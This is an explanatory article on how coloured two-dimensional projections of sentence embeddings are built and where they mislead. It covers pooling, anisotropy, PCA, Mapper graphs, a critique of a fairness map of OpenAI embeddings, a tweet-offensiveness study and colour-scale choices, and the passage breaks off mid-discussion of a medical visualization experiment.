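# Coloured projections of sentence embeddings: how they are made, how they mislead, and what they can prove

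## How sentences become coloured points

A coloured projection of sentence embeddings is a scatter plot in which each point stands for one sentence. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a rule reduces the vectors to two or three dimensions. Each point is then coloured by a score for its sentence, such as how fair or how true people judge it to be. If the fair sentences gather on one side and the unfair ones on the other, researchers may take the pattern as evidence that the model represents fairness. The strength of that evidence depends on choices that the finished plot does not show.

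### From text to one vector

The software first cuts the sentence into tokens, the units a language model operates on. A token can be a whole word, but tokenizers often split one word into several tokens. When this happens, *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) averages the vectors of the pieces. The model gives each token a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer adds information from other tokens to a token's vector. The vectors the layers produce are called hidden vectors, or hidden states. A twelve-token sentence in a 32-layer model produces 384 of them, but the plot shows each sentence as a single point.

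The researcher picks a layer and merges its token vectors into one, a step called pooling. Mean pooling averages the vectors coordinate by coordinate, and it is the default in *Sentence-BERT* (2019), an early and widely copied recipe for sentence embeddings. Max pooling keeps the largest value that each coordinate reaches anywhere in the sentence, which preserves a signal present in only a few tokens but also any outlier. Last-token pooling keeps only the final vector, but in a text-generating model that vector can depend on the entire sentence, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) therefore treats it as a kind of summary.

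The choice of pooling rule matters a good deal. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) tested how well vectors from one untuned text generator, Llama-3.2-1B, sorted texts into known groups across 21 datasets, changing only the pooling. Mean pooling scored 45.8%, last-token pooling 33.2%, and the vector of a special end-of-sequence token 23.4%. Mean pooling also did best in *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), where the alternatives included a pooling rule with learned weights, but it isn't always best. The embedding method in *Text2Token* (2025) works better with last-token pooling, while a rival method, LLM2Vec, works better with mean pooling. In *Measuring Concept Content*, the best rule differed between environmental and social themes.

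### Embedding models and text generators

The phrase "sentence embedding" can mean two different things. One is a vector from a dedicated embedding model, which has no other function than to produce such vectors. Contrastive training moves the pooled vectors of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) names Qwen3-Embedding and Gemini Embedding among the current models that rank competitively on a large multilingual benchmark.

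A sentence's vector can also be a pooled hidden state from a text-generating model. Ordinary training shapes these hidden states to predict the next token and does not require the distance between two sentences to mean anything.

Developers often build an embedding model by retraining a text generator specifically to change its vectors, so a plot of the embedding model's vectors does not show the generator's. If a fairness pattern appears in the embedding model's output, showing that the same company's chatbot shares it would take separate evidence from the chatbot's own hidden states.

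### Dot products, cosines and directions

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … The length of a vector, ‖x‖, is the square root of x·x. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖), so it depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A direction is a vector u of length 1, and a sentence's position along it is the number s = u·x, where x is the sentence's embedding.

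The vectors (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) are 10 apart. Their dot product is 1 + 0 − 25 = −24 and each has length √26, so their cosine is −24/26, about −0.92, which means they point in almost opposite directions. But a plot of only the first two coordinates puts both at (1, 0), because it omits the direction u = (0, 0, 1), along which their positions are 5 and −5.

Dropping perpendicular directions in this way can shrink distances but never increase them. Two embeddings are therefore at least as far apart as their points on the plot, and they may be any distance apart even if those points overlap.

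Before projecting, researchers usually normalise the vectors, centre them, or both. Normalising divides each vector by its length, so that the dot product of two vectors equals their cosine and the squared distance between them equals 2 minus twice that cosine. Most embedding models already do this. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, found unit-length output in 28 of the 29 models they checked. Centring subtracts the average of all the vectors from each one, which preserves the distances between them but can change every cosine.

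### Choosing the axes

Principal component analysis, or PCA, picks the axes from the data. After centring, it finds the direction u₁ along which the positions u₁·x have the largest variance, called the first principal component or PC1. It then finds u₂, the direction of largest remaining variance at right angles to u₁, and so on, one component per dimension. A PCA plot places each sentence at (u₁·x, u₂·x), where x is the sentence's centred vector. A component's share of explained variance is the variance along it divided by the total variance, and careful authors print this share on the axis.

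PCA would have separated the two sentences in the example above if they were the whole dataset, because all their variance lies in the third coordinate. But it can hide a difference when other properties vary more. Suppose that a thousand sentences have three uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 60, 39 and 1, and that the third coordinate is +1 for every true sentence and −1 for every false one. The first two components explain 99% of the variance, so a plot of them looks nearly complete. Yet true and false sentences are mixed throughout the plot, even though the sign of the third coordinate would separate them without error. A property that accounts for 1% of the variance may not appear in the top two components, so its absence from a PCA plot is weak evidence that it is absent from the vectors.

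Other projection rules do not use straight axes. Neighbour embeddings such as t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep nearby points close together, with little weight on preserving long distances. Mapper replaces the points with a graph of clusters.

### Shared components and giant coordinates

Vectors from language models tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy and usually pictured as a narrow cone. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine between randomly chosen words in three early models. Vectors that spread evenly in all directions would average 0. In GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 through 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Anisotropy makes raw similarities hard to interpret. If random pairs average 0.99, a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word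 means that those uses are less similar than two random words typically are.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced the cone to a few coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed. In layer 11 of a model called XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates supplied 99.6% of the average cosine. In layer 11 of BERT, a model Google released in 2018, they deleted one coordinate and recomputed all the similarities. The new values accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the old ones, so the ranking of pairs by similarity had depended mostly on that coordinate.

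Both studies examined words, in models that are now old. For plots of current sentence embeddings, it helps to separate two properties that the cone picture combines, because PCA removes one and is strongly affected by the other.

One harmless reason unrelated sentences can have high cosines is that their embeddings share a component. Each embedding is a sum x = m + r, where m is the average over all sentences and r is what is particular to that sentence. For unrelated sentences the r parts cancel on average, so the mean dot product is m·m, the squared length of m. Across 38 embedding models, Ren and colleagues found lengths of m between 0.19 and 0.86, which for unit vectors means average cosines between about 0.04 and 0.74. (They deliberately added models with long mean vectors, so the sample does not show what is typical.) Centring removes m, and PCA centres first. Skipping that step wastes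 an axis. In the five models where Ren and colleagues compared the first component of the uncentred vectors with m, the two practically coincided in four and were close in the fifth.

The harmful kind is a coordinate or direction with enormous variance, which centring does not reduce. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that a low average cosine after centring does not rule out this problem. Points spread evenly along a single line through the origin have pairwise cosines of +1 and −1, which average to zero, but the points fill only one dimension.

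Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured both quantities for nineteen models. Seven of them:

| Model | Type | Mean cosine of random pairs | Variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | text generator | 0.996 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | text generator | 0.572 | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | text generator | 0.466 | 3.2% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | embedding model | 0.406 | 2.6% |
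| E5-large | embedding model | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| BGE-large | embedding model | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | embedding model | 0.018 | 0.4% |

E5-large has higher cosines than Qwen2.5-7B but no dominant coordinate. Nearly all of its crowding comes from a component that the vectors share, and centring removes it. Contrastive training usually spreads the vectors out. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026), the same invoice texts had an average cosine of 0.28 under a Sentence-BERT model and 0.93 under DeBERTa, a language model without such training. But E5-Mistral-7B stayed fairly crowded after contrastive training, so crowding has to be measured for each model. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) likewise finds that recent embedding models differ in how evenly they fill the space, and that more evenness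 does not help on every task. The samples of Parupudi and of Ren and colleagues do not include Gemini Embedding, Qwen3-Embedding or any OpenAI embedding model, so an author who uses one of these would have to report its geometry.

A PCA plot of a crowded model mostly shows the dominant directions, which don't carry the meaning. When Parupudi removed the top ten principal directions from the nine most crowded models, the agreement between cosine similarity and the reference labels for sentence pairs rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Doing the same to the ten well-spread models lowered the agreement slightly, because their leading directions do carry meaning.

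Well-spread models have the opposite problem, because a two-dimensional PCA plot leaves out most of their variance. The participation ratio, a standard measure of effective dimension, is 1 divided by the sum of the components' squared shares of the variance. Parupudi's figure for the embedding model BGE-base works out at about 118 of its 768 dimensions. The squared shares of the top two components therefore add up to at most 1/118. The shares themselves add up to at most √(2/118), or 13%, so a two-dimensional PCA plot of those vectors leaves out at least 87% of the variance.

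In the middle layers of text generators, PC1 can hold a far larger share of the variance than the table suggests. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that it held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance of token vectors in the middle layers of ten models. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, PC1 explained 93% of the variance in layer 3, but only 5% at the input and 6% after the final normalisation. The cause is a few tokens with very long vectors, often just the opening token of the text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that one such token is enough to dominate the uncentred data. The leading direction is the one that maximises the sum of the tokens' squared positions along it, so that sum must be at least as large as the sum along the long token's own direction, which already includes that token's entire squared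 length.

If the opening token gets nearly the same giant vector b in every sentence, mean pooling over n tokens adds about b/n to the sentence's embedding. A ten-token sentence then gets twice as much of b as a twenty-token one, and the first axis of the plot (PC1) can end up tracking sentence length. Leaving out the opening token often helps. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, Delisle and Tan still found a share of 99.7% without the opening token.

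### Where the colour comes from

The last step gives each point a colour score, and the score can come from four places.

Human ratings are the cleanest source of colours because the raters never saw the vectors. They can still mislead if people rate long or rude sentences as less fair, because the colour then also follows length or rudeness. A score from another model, such as a sentiment classifier, also comes from outside the plotted vectors. It is less independent than human ratings, though, because both models may have learned from much the same text and may respond to the same words.

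When the colours come from the studied model's own output, they no longer have a separate source from the positions, because a text generator computes its output from its hidden vectors. In the last layer the link is exact. The model's raw score for a possible next token is the dot product of the final vector x with a fixed vector w for that token, so its preference for "yes" over "no" is (w_yes − w_no)·x (plus a constant in some models). Up to scale, this is the position of x along the direction w_yes − w_no. If the final vectors are coloured by this preference, the full space must therefore contain a perfect colour gradient along that direction, whatever the sentences are about. In earlier layers the relation is less simple, but the model still computes its output from the plotted vectors.

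The fourth source is a function of the plotted vectors, such as the position s = u·x along a chosen direction, the distance to a reference sentence, or a cluster number. If the colours show s and u lies in the plane of the plot, they must change smoothly from one side to the other, even for vectors of random numbers. The colouring can usefully show which way u points, but a smooth gradient is no evidence that the model represents fairness or truth. Evidence of that would have to come from how u was found and whether s agrees with scores from another source.

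### Three claims

Authors draw three different conclusions from coloured projections, and they need increasingly strong evidence.

1. The score is recoverable from the vectors. Some rule that takes the vectors as input predicts the score for held-out sentences, meaning sentences that played no part in fitting the rule.
2. The vectors are organised by the score. Differences in the score account for much of how the sentences lie relative to one another: which are neighbours, or which way the cloud is longest.
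3. The model uses the score. Changing the part of the vectors that carries it changes what the model does.

The usual test of recoverability is a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on the vectors. Ethayarajh's premise is that if a simple linear model can predict a property accurately, the vectors must encode that property in some form. This is a modest claim, because a thousand coordinates encode a great many properties in some form. In the made-up dataset with variances of 60, 39 and 1, truth is perfectly recoverable, but the vectors are clearly not organised by it. A coloured plot gives its most direct evidence about organisation, and only for the directions that the projection kept.

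Testing whether a model uses a particular direction requires an intervention. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers of their models and measured how far the predicted word probabilities moved. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions. A model can also rely heavily on a direction that holds only 1% of the variance.

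Delisle and Tan's experiments show that the three claims need not all hold for the same direction. They trained classifiers on pooled hidden vectors to recognise features such as sentiment and news topic. With the full vectors, average accuracy was between 79% and 86%, depending on the model. Removing PC1 changed it by no more than 0.2 percentage points, while using PC1 alone reduced it to between 38% and 40%. So the direction along which the points vary most held almost nothing about the content of the text. Yet when they fixed PC1 at its average value inside Llama-3.1-8B, the model's prediction error rose sharply, from 2.60 to 4.61, so the model plainly uses PC1. It seems to use it as a marker of position, since the error returned to 2.60 when they gave PC1 its average value for each place in the text.

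## A fairness map of OpenAI sentence embeddings

*Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?* (Fitz, 2023) maps sentences about fair and unfair acts, using 1,536-dimensional embeddings from an OpenAI model. The map is a Mapper graph with nodes coloured by a fairness score. Fair sentences lie on one side and unfair ones on the other. Fitz concludes that the embeddings are organised by fairness into two "submanifolds", which here means roughly two connected regions of the space. Fitz also suggests that the model uses this organisation, and that it partly explains ChatGPT's ability to judge whether a situation is fair.

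Most of the pattern follows from how Fitz built the graph. The exception is one panel, coloured by human judgements, which supports a narrower conclusion.

### The fairness score

The score starts from five pairs of phrases:

| Theme | Fair phrase (added) | Unfair phrase (subtracted) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | "it was beneficial" | "it was harmful" |
| Joy | "it was joyous" | "it was sad" |
| Reward | "was free to and rewarded" | "was sent to prison and punished" |
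| Benefit to society | "it was beneficial to society" | "it was not beneficial to society" |
| Responsibility | "it was very respondible" | "it was very irresponsible" |

Fitz subtracts the embedding of each unfair phrase from the embedding of its fair partner and adds up the five differences, v = (p₁ − q₁) + … + (p₅ − q₅), where pᵢ is the embedding of a fair phrase and qᵢ that of its unfair partner. The fairness score of a sentence with embedding x is its position along v, u·x, where u = v/‖v‖. Since v·x is the sum of the five terms pᵢ·x − qᵢ·x, each pair raises the score if the sentence is more similar to the fair phrase than to the unfair one.

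Two of the five pairs are about benefit, so the sum counts benefit twice. Pairs whose vectors lie farther apart also move the sum more. "It was not beneficial to society" probably lies close to its partner, because the two differ by one word, but Fitz doesn't report how far apart the vectors in each pair are. Fitz also spells "responsible" as "respondible", and if that spelling went into the model, one of the ten vectors represents misspelled text.

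All the embeddings share a component m, which adds the same amount, u·m, to every score. Centring the embeddings would remove this shift, but Fitz does not mention doing this. Without centring, there is no reason to treat a score of zero as the border between fair and unfair.

### How Mapper builds the graph

Gurjeet Singh, Facundo Mémoli and Gunnar Carlsson published Mapper, a method for summarising the shape of high-dimensional data, in 2007. It can be applied to sentences.

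1. Compute one number for each sentence, its lens value. Fitz's lens is the fairness score.
2. Cover the range of lens values with intervals that overlap slightly. A sentence in an overlap belongs to both intervals.
3. Take the sentences in each interval and cluster them by their full embeddings, with all 1,536 coordinates. Each cluster becomes a node, and Fitz draws larger nodes for clusters with more sentences.
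4. Draw an edge between two nodes if they share at least one sentence.

Fitz chose Mapper because the clustering in its third step puts sentences with the same score but very different content into different nodes. The graph can therefore have branches and loops that a plain projection onto the score would hide.

A small example shows what the other steps do. Six sentences have scores of −0.9, −0.5, −0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Four intervals cover the range from −1 to 1, and each overlaps the next by 0.1. Suppose the clustering finds one cluster in each interval.

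| Node | Interval | Scores of its sentences | Average score | Edge to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 to −0.45 | −0.9, −0.5 | −0.70 | B |
| B | −0.55 to 0.05 | −0.5, −0.2 | −0.35 | A |
| C | −0.05 to 0.55 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.40 | D |
| D | 0.45 to 1 | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.65 | C |

The graph splits into an unfair piece, A and B, and a fair piece, C and D, because no sentence scores between −0.05 and 0.05. A seventh sentence with a score of 0.02 would belong to both B and C and join the two pieces, if the clustering kept it with its neighbours.

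### What the construction guarantees

Fitz uses the fairness score both as the lens and as the colour. Every sentence in a node has a score from the same interval, so the node's average lies in that interval too. The averages in the example therefore run in order, from −0.70 to 0.65, and this gradient from unfair to fair would appear even if the embeddings were random numbers.

The lens also restricts the edges. *Improving Mapper's Robustness by Varying Resolution According to Lens-Space Density* (Ruscitti and McInnes, 2024) explains that analysts often choose the intervals so that each one overlaps only its immediate neighbours, and then edges can join only clusters from consecutive intervals. Edges between fair and unfair nodes can therefore occur only near a score of zero, and a strongly fair node can't share an edge with a strongly unfair one, however similar their sentences are in other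 respects. "The guard helped the man" and "The guard hurt the man" may well be closer to each other in the full space than either is to a sentence about a tax refund. But if their scores are 0.4 and −0.4, and the intervals are narrower than that difference, no edge will join their nodes.

The made-up dataset from the previous section is an extreme case, because the coordinate that separates true sentences (+1) from false ones (−1) accounts for only 1% of the variance. If that coordinate is the lens, no interval of ordinary width contains both values, so Mapper returns separate pieces for the true and false sentences, each with a uniform colour. The gap between the two groups is only 2, while two random sentences are typically about 14 apart. The graph would look like Fitz's, but "two submanifolds" would describe the data poorly.

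Fitz also gives two different accounts of the middle of the graph. According to the figure's caption, a single cluster of morally ambiguous sentences links the fair part to the unfair part, but according to the main text, the two regions are disconnected and no edge joins a node in the fair box to a node in the unfair box. The ambiguous cluster could link the two parts without such an edge if it sits outside the boxes and has an edge to each side, but then the regions are not disconnected. In any case, Mapper produces an ambiguous cluster in the middle whenever one interval straddles zero, because that interval collects sentences with slightly positive and slightly negative scores.

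### One piece or two

The two halves join only if a sentence falls in the overlap near zero, and that depends on the settings. Fitz does not report the number of intervals, the amount of overlap or the clustering method.

A rough calculation shows that these settings can determine whether the same data give one piece or two. Suppose that near zero the corpus has 10 sentences per unit of score, scattered independently. An overlap of width w then contains 10w sentences on average and is empty with probability e^(−10w). If the scores run from −1 to 1, ten intervals with 20% overlap make each overlap 0.04 wide, and the overlap near zero is empty with probability e^(−0.4), about 0.67. With five intervals and 50% overlap, the width is 0.2 and the probability falls to e^(−2), about 0.14.

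Some clustering methods can also cut the link, because they discard sentences with no close neighbours as noise. If such a method discarded a quarter of the sentences in the wider overlap, the probability of a break would rise from 0.14 to e^(−1.5), about 0.22.

Ruscitti and McInnes encountered this sensitivity when they embedded research papers as vectors and used the submission date as the lens. They found it hard to choose a single interval width because papers arrive far more often in computer science than in number theory. When lens values are dense in some places and sparse in others, small changes in the width can change the graph considerably, so they let the width vary with the density. Solunke, Guardieiro and colleagues (2024) describe the same trade-off in *MOUNTAINEER*. Many intervals or little overlap can produce a loosely connected graph with a great many nodes, while too much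 overlap links too many of them. Solunke and colleagues choose the settings automatically by looking for values at which the graph is stable.

Fitz's scores may well be uneven in this way. Fitz describes the corpus behind one figure as half fair and half unfair sentences, as judged by humans. If whoever assembled it picked clear cases, few sentences will have scores near zero, and a gap there reflects the choice of sentences as well as the model.

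Mapper still has mathematical support. Ruscitti and McInnes cite proofs that, with enough data and suitably narrow intervals, the graph converges to the Reeb graph, which has one piece for each connected piece of the underlying space, whatever the lens. If the embeddings consist of two disconnected regions, one fair and one unfair, a graph built with another lens should also have separate fair and unfair pieces. Fitz uses only the fairness lens, so the paper does not test this.

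Fitz argues that the separation comes from training, since before training it could arise only with infinitesimal probability. But Fitz ran no untrained model, and the calculation above doesn't depend on training. An untrained model's embeddings would give the same smooth gradient, and would also give a break near zero whenever the overlap there happened to be empty.

### Which model the map describes

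Fitz says the vectors come from a "GPT-3.5 based embedding model" but doesn't name the model more specifically. Elsewhere in the paper, Fitz describes them as neural activity in the foundation model of ChatGPT, and the two halves of the graph as different activation patterns inside its layers.

The data do not support that step. Even if the embedding model started from GPT-3.5's weights, its vectors are not ChatGPT's hidden states, which the paper does not include. Supporting the further suggestion that the shape of the embeddings helps ChatGPT judge fairness would require an intervention on ChatGPT itself.

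### The panel coloured by human judgements

One figure in the paper shows the Mapper graph of the corpus twice, coloured by the fairness score on the left and by human judgements (1 for fair, −1 for unfair) on the right. The lens does not use the human labels, so nothing in Mapper forces fair-labelled sentences to one end of the graph.

Fitz presents the panels as a match between the score and human opinion. If they do match, a score that needs only ten phrases and no training on labelled sentences sorts this corpus roughly as people do. That would be evidence that fairness labels, or something closely related to them, can be recovered from the vectors. The vectors need not be organised by fairness, though, because the graph would look the same if the fairness direction accounted for only 1% of the variance.

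It is hard to say how good the match is, because Fitz gives no accuracy or correlation, and each node's colour averages over its sentences, so a reader can't count the errors. An earlier paper that Fitz co-authored gives some idea of what to expect. *Measuring a Text's Fairness Dimensions Using Machine Learning* (Izzidien, Romero and colleagues, 2021) used the same five pairs of phrases with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google embedding model unrelated to GPT, and reached an F1 score of 81.0 on a list of 200 sentences. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of sentences classed as fair that really are fair) and recall (the share of fair sentences that the method finds), and a perfect classifier scores 100. The published version, *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings* (Izzidien, Fitz and colleagues, 2022), gives 79.8.

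Izzidien and colleagues also tried the most obvious direction, "it was fair" minus "it was unfair". It reached only 55.2, not far above the 50 that random guessing would give on a balanced list. The direction that agrees with human fairness labels is instead a blend of benefit, joy, reward and responsibility, so the fairness score may measure how pleasant a sentence is. In the same paper, it had a correlation of 0.66 with an ordinary sentiment score.

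Pleasantness and fairness agree for most everyday sentences, so a sentiment score could do well on a list of them. They differ for sentences such as "The court jailed the murderer", which many people would call fair, or "The guard enjoyed the bribe". Fitz's score seems likely to get the first wrong, because "was sent to prison and punished" is at its unfair end. A corpus with many such sentences, coloured by human judgements of fairness, would test the fairness interpretation much better than one in which fair acts are also pleasant.

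### The same kind of score on word vectors

Before the score was used on GPT embeddings, *Word vector embeddings hold social ontological relations* (Izzidien, 2021) built a similar one from the GloVe vectors of single words: responsibility − irresponsibility + joy − pain + beneficial − harmful + liberty − prison. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, calculated from counts of which words occur near each other, and has no layers that process a sentence.

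Izzidien tested the score on 188 verbs that other researchers had labelled as things to do or not to do, and classed each verb by the sign of its cosine with the fairness vector. This put 180 of the 188 on the correct side, for an F1 of 95.7. Replacing "joy" with "joyous" raised the reported F1 to 97.0, a difference of three verbs. Izzidien measured that gain on the same list that had prompted the change, so it is weak evidence of how either version would do on new verbs. The original wording also reached 0.97 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with word2vec, a method that gives each word a fixed vector, when trained on news articles.

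These results weaken the case that Fitz's map reveals something specific to GPT. If simple word statistics already contain a direction that separates "thank" from "torture", a similar direction in a much larger model's embeddings is unsurprising. It shows that the larger model kept a regularity found in ordinary text. An "understanding of fairness", in Fitz's sense, would have to be something that the word vectors lack.

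The 95.7 is for single verbs, though, so it does not show that GloVe would match Fitz's embeddings on the sentences in the fairness corpus. Izzidien himself notes that killing a taxi driver is unfair and killing weeds is not, although the verb is the same. He also scored 18 very short sentences by adding up their word vectors, and 15 were classed correctly. In one of the errors, "Boy kick baby happily" scored 0.054, higher than the 0.047 for "boy help baby". The word "happily" outweighed "kick", because a sum of word vectors cannot represent who did what to whom. A model that processes whole sentences might do better, but Fitz does not test whether GPT embeddings have this advantage. That would require scoring the same corpus with the same phrases, once with the OpenAI embeddings and once with averaged word vectors, and reporting both accuracies.

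The word-level results also strengthen the suspicion that the score tracks pleasantness. With "joy" in the score, the most unfair entry on the list was "gangrene", ahead of "torture", "rape" and "murder". Gangrene is horrible, but nobody can commit it, fairly or unfairly. Across the 188 verbs, the score correlated at 0.71 with a standard sentiment score. On a shorter list, where the acts to do included "picnic" and "brunch", the correlation was 0.85. Izzidien expected some overlap and argued that a correlation below 1 shows that the score measures more than sentiment. But two imperfect measures of sentiment would also correlate at less than 1. Izzidien also argues that a speeding ticket can be fair even though the driver is annoyed to get it, but his verb list cannot test cases like that.

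### Random lenses and independent colours

In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) applied Mapper to a different question and included several checks that Fitz left out. They studied 10,753 English tweets, each of which five American raters had marked as offensive or not. The majority vote is the human label, and the size of the majority (5–0, 4–1 or 3–2) shows how ambiguous the tweet is. The vectors came from RoBERTa-Large, a language model that Facebook released in 2019, both before and after fine-tuning (extra training) on tweets with these labels. Each tweet's embedding was the 1,024-coordinate vector from the final layer for a special token at the start of the text.

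They built each graph with six different lenses:

- the position along the line from the average non-offensive tweet to the average offensive one;
- the position along the first principal component;
- the largest cosine distance to any training tweet, a measure of how unusual the tweet is;
- the length of the vector;
- the positions along two random directions.

They computed the lenses from the training tweets and drew the graphs from held-out ones. All six lenses used 40 intervals, 30% overlap and the same clustering method. The colours came from human labels or the model's predictions, never from the lens, so a uniformly coloured piece is a finding about the data, unlike Fitz's gradient.

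To measure uniformity, Rair and colleagues counted the connected pieces of each graph in which at least 90% of the tweets had the same label. The table gives the percentage of such pieces after fine-tuning, for the most ambiguous tweets and the least ambiguous ones:

| Lens | Human label, 3–2 vote | Human label, 5–0 vote | Prediction, 3–2 vote | Prediction, 5–0 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line between class averages | 40.0 | 82.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
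| First principal component | 42.5 | 89.8 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Distance to training tweets | 28.6 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Vector length | 15.4 | 83.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random direction 1 | 36.4 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 100.0 |
| Random direction 2 | 26.3 | 72.7 | 94.7 | 97.0 |

The random lenses do as well as the meaningful ones. By human label, they average 31% for the 3–2 tweets and 84% for the 5–0 tweets, while the other four lenses average 32% and 81%. The best lens for the 5–0 tweets is a random direction. The uniform pieces must therefore come largely from the clustering, which uses the full vectors, rather than from the choice of lens. This means that the lens did not create Rair and colleagues' result, but also that a tidy graph is no evidence that its lens direction means anything. Fitz could have run the same test by replacing the fairness lens with a random direction and colouring the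 nodes by human judgement. If the fair and unfair sentences had still formed separate pieces, that would have been evidence of organisation.

Fine-tuning raised uniformity by human label with every lens, including the random ones. The tweets and settings stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the extra training fairly well. No such comparison supports Fitz's claim about what training does to a model.

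Part of the difference between the two human-label columns could come from the mix of labels rather than from how the model arranges ambiguous tweets. The clustering method accepted clusters of only two tweets, and small clusters are often uniform by chance, especially when one label is common. Only 21% of the 5–0 test tweets are offensive, so two picked at random have the same label 67% of the time. For the 3–2 tweets, 45% of which are offensive, the figure is about 50%.

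The number of pieces also depends on the settings here. Rair and colleagues varied them on the 5–0 tweets with one of the random lenses. At 10% to 20% overlap the graph broke into many small pieces, at 30% to 40% the pieces began to merge, and beyond 50% false links multiplied. More than 50 intervals left many nodes isolated. They chose 40 intervals and 30% overlap after looking at the graphs. They advise readers to compare graphs made under the same settings and not to treat any one graph as the true geometry. After fine-tuning, the clustering also discarded up to 27% of the tweets as noise. It discarded the most when the lens was the line between the class averages or the first principal component, and Rair and colleagues suggest that tweets near the boundary between the classes are among those most often dropped. With a lens that follows the property of interest, as Fitz's does, the clustering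 may therefore drop the sentences that would have connected the two sides.

Their most striking result is that, for the 3–2 tweets, an average of 98% of the pieces are uniform by prediction but only 31.5% are uniform by human label. Rair and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, with the model assigning one label to a whole region where people disagree. But the classifier computes its predictions from the same vectors that are in the graph, and it tends to give similar vectors the same prediction, so high uniformity by prediction is partly expected. The low uniformity by human label then largely follows from the error rate, since the model agrees with the majority on only 61.5% of the 3–2 tweets. If every piece has a single prediction and more than a third of the predictions are wrong, many pieces must contain a mixture of human labels.

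The result varies a good deal between models, so the expected part does not explain all of it. In the main text, Rair and colleagues describe near-perfect uniformity by prediction for the other models they tested, but their appendix gives much lower figures for two of them. In BERT-Base, 59% of the pieces for 3–2 tweets and 69% for 5–0 tweets were uniform by prediction. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the figures were 63% and 67%. Yet BERT-Base classified the tweets almost as accurately as RoBERTa-Large, with 60.7% against 61.5% on the 3–2 tweets and 93.4% against 95.4% on the 5–0 tweets. Models with similar accuracy can therefore produce very different graphs.

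## What colour scales add to a plot and what they hide

A colour scale is the rule that turns a sentence's score into the colour of its point. The same positions and scores can show a sharp border between fair and unfair sentences under one scale and a gentle blend under another. Sequential scales run from low to high in a single order, usually dark to light, like the purple-to-yellow colours of Fitz's nodes. Diverging scales have a neutral colour in the middle, often white, and a different hue on each side. Rainbow scales, of which jet is the best known, pass through blue, green, yellow and red.

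### Bands in a smooth score

The usual objection to rainbow scales is that equal steps in the score don't add equal visible differences in colour. Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020), in *The misuse of colour in science communication*, measure this by adding up the differences along the scale, using a standard formula for how different two colours look to people. In the rainbow scale jet, the greens look alike over a wide stretch, while the yellow is the brightest colour and attracts the eye, although it is neither at the end of the scale nor in the middle. Crameri and colleagues calculate that a value can look wrong by more than 7% of the range. For scores from −1 to 1, 7% is 0.14, so a sentence with a score of 0 could look like one with a score of 0.14.

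Suppose the score rises steadily from left to right across a plot of sentences, with no gaps. The jet colour scale makes the plot appear to have bands, with borders where the hue changes quickly, and a reader may mistake the bands for groups of sentences. A simple check is to shift the limits of the scale; if a border moves to different sentences, the scale created it.

A scale can produce bands even when its colours change evenly. Reda, in *Rainbow Colormaps*, grouped neighbouring colours that people tend to call by the same name. Jet had six groups, and so did a blue-orange diverging scale that changes evenly by the usual measure. Viridis, a popular sequential scale that runs from purple through blue and green to yellow, had four. A scale from light to dark blue had two.

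Colours can also mislead through unintended emotional connotations, according to *Susceptibility of domain experts to color manipulation indicate a need for design principles in data visualization* (2021). This is a particular risk for moral scores, because using red for unfair and green for fair can lead readers to judge a region before they have read any of its sentences. Red and green are also a poor choice because the most common form of colour-vision deficiency makes them hard to tell apart. Crameri and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8% of men and 0.5% of women have some form of colour-vision deficiency.

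### What readers find under different scales

The 7% figure comes from a formula, and only experiments can show how much such distortions affect readers. In *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis*, Borkin, Gajos and colleagues (2011) tested 21 medical students on images of coronary arteries. The colours showed shear stress, the friction of blood against the artery wall, which is low where dangerous deposits tend to form. The students had to mark every region of low stress, and specialists had prepared the correct answers. Each student used either a rainbow scale or a diverging scale from red through white to black, and saw both flat diagrams and three-dimensional models.

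In the flat diagrams, students with the rainbow scale found 62% of the regions and those with the diverging scale found 91%, according to Borkin and colleagues' presentation of the results. In the three-dimensional models, the rainbow group found 39% and the diverging group found about 82% more, or roughly 71%. The two groups' scores hardly overlapped. If the groups had 10 and 11 members, the test statistic reported for the flat diagrams means that, of the 110 possible pairs with one student from each group, the rainbow student did better in only about one.

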